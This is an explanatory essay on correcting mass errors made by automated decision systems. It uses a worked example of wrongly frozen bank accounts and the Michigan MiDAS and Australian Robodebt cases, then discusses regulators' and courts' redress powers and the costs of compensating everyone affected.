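- the inputs, with the values the software used at the time
- the version of the model and of any fixed rules
- the threshold
- the output, such as the score and its main factors
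- the action, including when it ended and what the company told the customer.

The inputs to a past decision are the easiest part to lose. If the company stores only a customer's current details, correcting her account opening date erases the evidence that it was wrong. The company also can't rerun scores it bought from a supplier unless the supplier has kept the old model.

Storage is cheap by comparison. At two kilobytes per decision, the example company would produce about 126 terabytes a year, which would cost a few thousand euros a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy law is a more serious constraint because the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of freezes and declines for as long as customers can bring claims, and records of approvals for a shorter time.

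### A fault in one freeze in 1,000

Suppose that for 90 days the reset dates cause 1 in 1,000 of the example company's freezes, all of them wrong. The fault affects about 17 people a day and 1,555 in total. If 15% of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals restore about 187 accounts. The company has to find the other 1,368 through a lookback.

The company could have noticed much sooner. About two customers a day win an appeal because of this fault, but they are among 223 who win for various reasons. Nobody will see the pattern if reviewers record only "freeze lifted". If they record the cause and someone stops the fault on the fifth day, it affects about 86 people instead of 1,555.

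After 90 days, the company searches its records for frozen accounts whose recorded opening date is later than their first statement. Suppose it finds 6,000 and reruns the decisions with the right dates.

| | Accounts |
|---|---|
| All freezes in 90 days | 1,555,200 |
| Freezes with a reset opening date | 6,000 |
| Not frozen when rerun | 1,700 |
| Already restored on appeal | 187 |
| Left to deal with | 1,513 |

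In this example, 1,368 of the remaining 1,513 accounts belong to honest customers who still can't use them. Thieves had taken over the other 145, and the wrong date happened to help catch them. The company doesn't know this split until people review the accounts. A random sample of 200 would contain about 19 stolen accounts, enough to show that reopening all the accounts at once would be a mistake. Returning 145 accounts to thieves would cost €72,500, at €500 each, while checking all 1,513 would cost about €15,000 and take 84 reviewers one day.

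The company should compensate all 1,555 customers whose accounts it wrongly froze, including the 187 who won their appeals, because unfreezing an account doesn't refund late fees caused by the freeze. At €200 each, that comes to €311,000.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency badly needed money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

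In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the MiDAS system spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two appeared to have hidden income. The software then sent a questionnaire and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS also searched old claims, some dating back to 2007. Many of the people it accused had therefore stopped claiming long before and had little reason to check their benefit accounts for messages.

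The state seized paychecks and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. Carr recounts that when people challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that the agency had no evidence. That finding alone should have prompted a search for other cases. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015.

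It then reviewed MiDAS's past cases. An early review, requested by Sander Levin, a member of Congress, covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In January 2017 the agency said it was also reviewing cases that the computer had flagged and staff had then handled (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

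The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The software had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals in total, which implies that the agency reversed roughly 44% of the remaining 22,589 cases.

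| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | About 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those MiDAS made alone, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But more than two in five were still wrong, so adding an employee to the process was a poor substitute for repairing it. The state took two years to finish counting the errors. The agency could have reviewed a random sample of about 550 of the cases MiDAS decided alone and estimated their error rate to within 3 percentage points in a few weeks. It could then have suspended collection from everyone while it reviewed the rest.

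The agency refunded $20.8 million, but the refunds didn't compensate people for a foreclosure or an eviction. For that they needed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), everyone who qualified was to receive more than the state had seized from them, and 969 people were to get hardship awards averaging $4,131.

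The agency first estimated that MiDAS affected 40,000 people or more, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded the people the state had harmed earliest. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The settlement therefore paid at most about 8% of the people in the original estimate.

### Australia's Robodebt

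Robodebt involved a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services took benefit recipients' annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the period it covered, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have been overpaid for six months. If she couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded repayment.

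The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Some people died by suicide after the government pursued them.

Before Robodebt, staff usually asked employers for pay records before raising a debt. The new scheme left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission into the scheme called its automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

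The government had many warnings. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. A proposal to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change, but the version prepared for Cabinet a few weeks later omitted this. In 2016, people who appealed began winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal doubted the accuracy of averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department neither appealed against the rulings it lost nor stopped using averaging. The decisions stayed private because the cases ended at the tribunal's first tier.

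The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But at an hour per decision and six hours a day, ten people could have read them all. Reading only the cases about averaging would have taken far less time.

InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes emails showing that the department also corrected one woman's debt to stop a test case. After she challenged the debt in the Federal Court, officials recalculated it from her actual income, but the software went on averaging everyone else's income.

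In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based only on averages. The following year it reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and it refunded what people had paid without requiring them to apply. The first settlement of a class action added A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was lawful, and the claimants' lawyers used them to reopen the case.

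Justice Jonathan Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million for administration. Under its terms:

- People from whom the government recovered more than they owed can take A$1,750 without proving any loss.
- Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them.
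- Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.
- People who were close to someone whose death a false debt contributed to can claim if they became mentally ill as a result.

The scheme's administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The company that funded the lawsuit asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation and has appealed against Beach's decision to allow it A$35 million, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

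The government had expected a package of measures, most of it Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Who can require a lookback

Regulators have the strongest powers, at least in UK finance. The FCA's complaints rules require firms to analyse the causes of individual complaints, consider whether the same causes affect other products, and correct them where reasonable. Under its guidance, firms should also consider redress for customers who suffered from a systemic problem but never complained. A bank that found the reset dates through one appeal would therefore have to check who else they had affected.

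The FCA can also set up a redress scheme for a whole industry. In October 2025 it proposed one for car loans on which lenders had paid dealers commission without properly telling the customer. The fault was in the lenders' contracts and disclosures, not in software, but it was repeated across an estimated 14.2 million agreements. Lenders would have to contact customers, including those who had never complained, and would pay about £700 per agreement on average. The FCA estimated that lenders would pay £8.2 billion in redress and £2.8 billion in administrative costs.

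Data protection authorities in the EU can order a company to correct data and bring its processing into line with the law, but they can't award compensation. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can order repayment as well as fines. It ordered both after Bank of America used a fraud filter to deny cardholders' claims.

**Ombudsmen** usually have less power to correct a fault for everyone affected. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a company in one customer's case, while Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a whole system but only recommend changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, but the Royal Commission found that the departments had deceived the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's later report, *Learning from merits review* (2024), recommends that agencies report trends in tribunal decisions to senior managers every quarter. The reports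 would include settled cases, where a department can most easily hide a fault.

Courts can compensate large groups, but the obstacles vary by country. EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court made this much harder for data protection claims by ruling that each person generally has to prove a loss. American banks often require customers to use individual arbitration, which rules out a class action. Collective cases are also slow. The Michigan case took almost nine years, and people are still receiving payments from the Australian one, which began in 2019.

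### Whether mass correction pays the wrong people

Companies may object that a lookback is expensive and will compensate some people whom the software treated correctly. Checking everyone first avoids this, but the checks can cost more than the undeserved payments. Let *s* be the share of recipients who were treated rightly, *P* the payment and *K* the cost of checking one case. If a check always gives the right answer, it saves money only when

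*s* × *P* > *K*

Of the 1,513 accounts in the example, 9.6% were rightly frozen. Paying €200 to everyone would waste about €19 per account, so it is worth spending €10 to check each one first. If a wrongly declined payment earns €5 in compensation and a check costs €1, the company should pay everyone unless more than a fifth of the declines were right. The formula leaves out the harm to honest customers who have to wait for the check, which is another reason to pay small sums at once.

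The objection is stronger for Robodebt. The average false claim was about A$4,070, and some of the people whose debts the government cancelled had been overpaid. At an hour per person, recalculating the debts would have taken about 330 employees one year, which could have been worth the money. However, the payslips were often years old, and the government had already demanded repayment without a lawful basis. It would have been fairer for the government to refund everyone first and then pursue only the debts it could prove.

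Requiring people to claim is a cheaper way to limit undeserved payments, but it excludes many people who deserve them. Only 39% of those eligible claimed in Michigan, and about 34% registered for the second Robodebt settlement. Beach noted that many of the people affected probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any compensation left over when the Australian scheme ends will go back to the government. The government's records show whom it took money from, and the 2021 settlement paid people without asking them to register. The government could have used those records to send the A$1,750 to everyone entitled to it, and asked for a claim only from those who wanted more.
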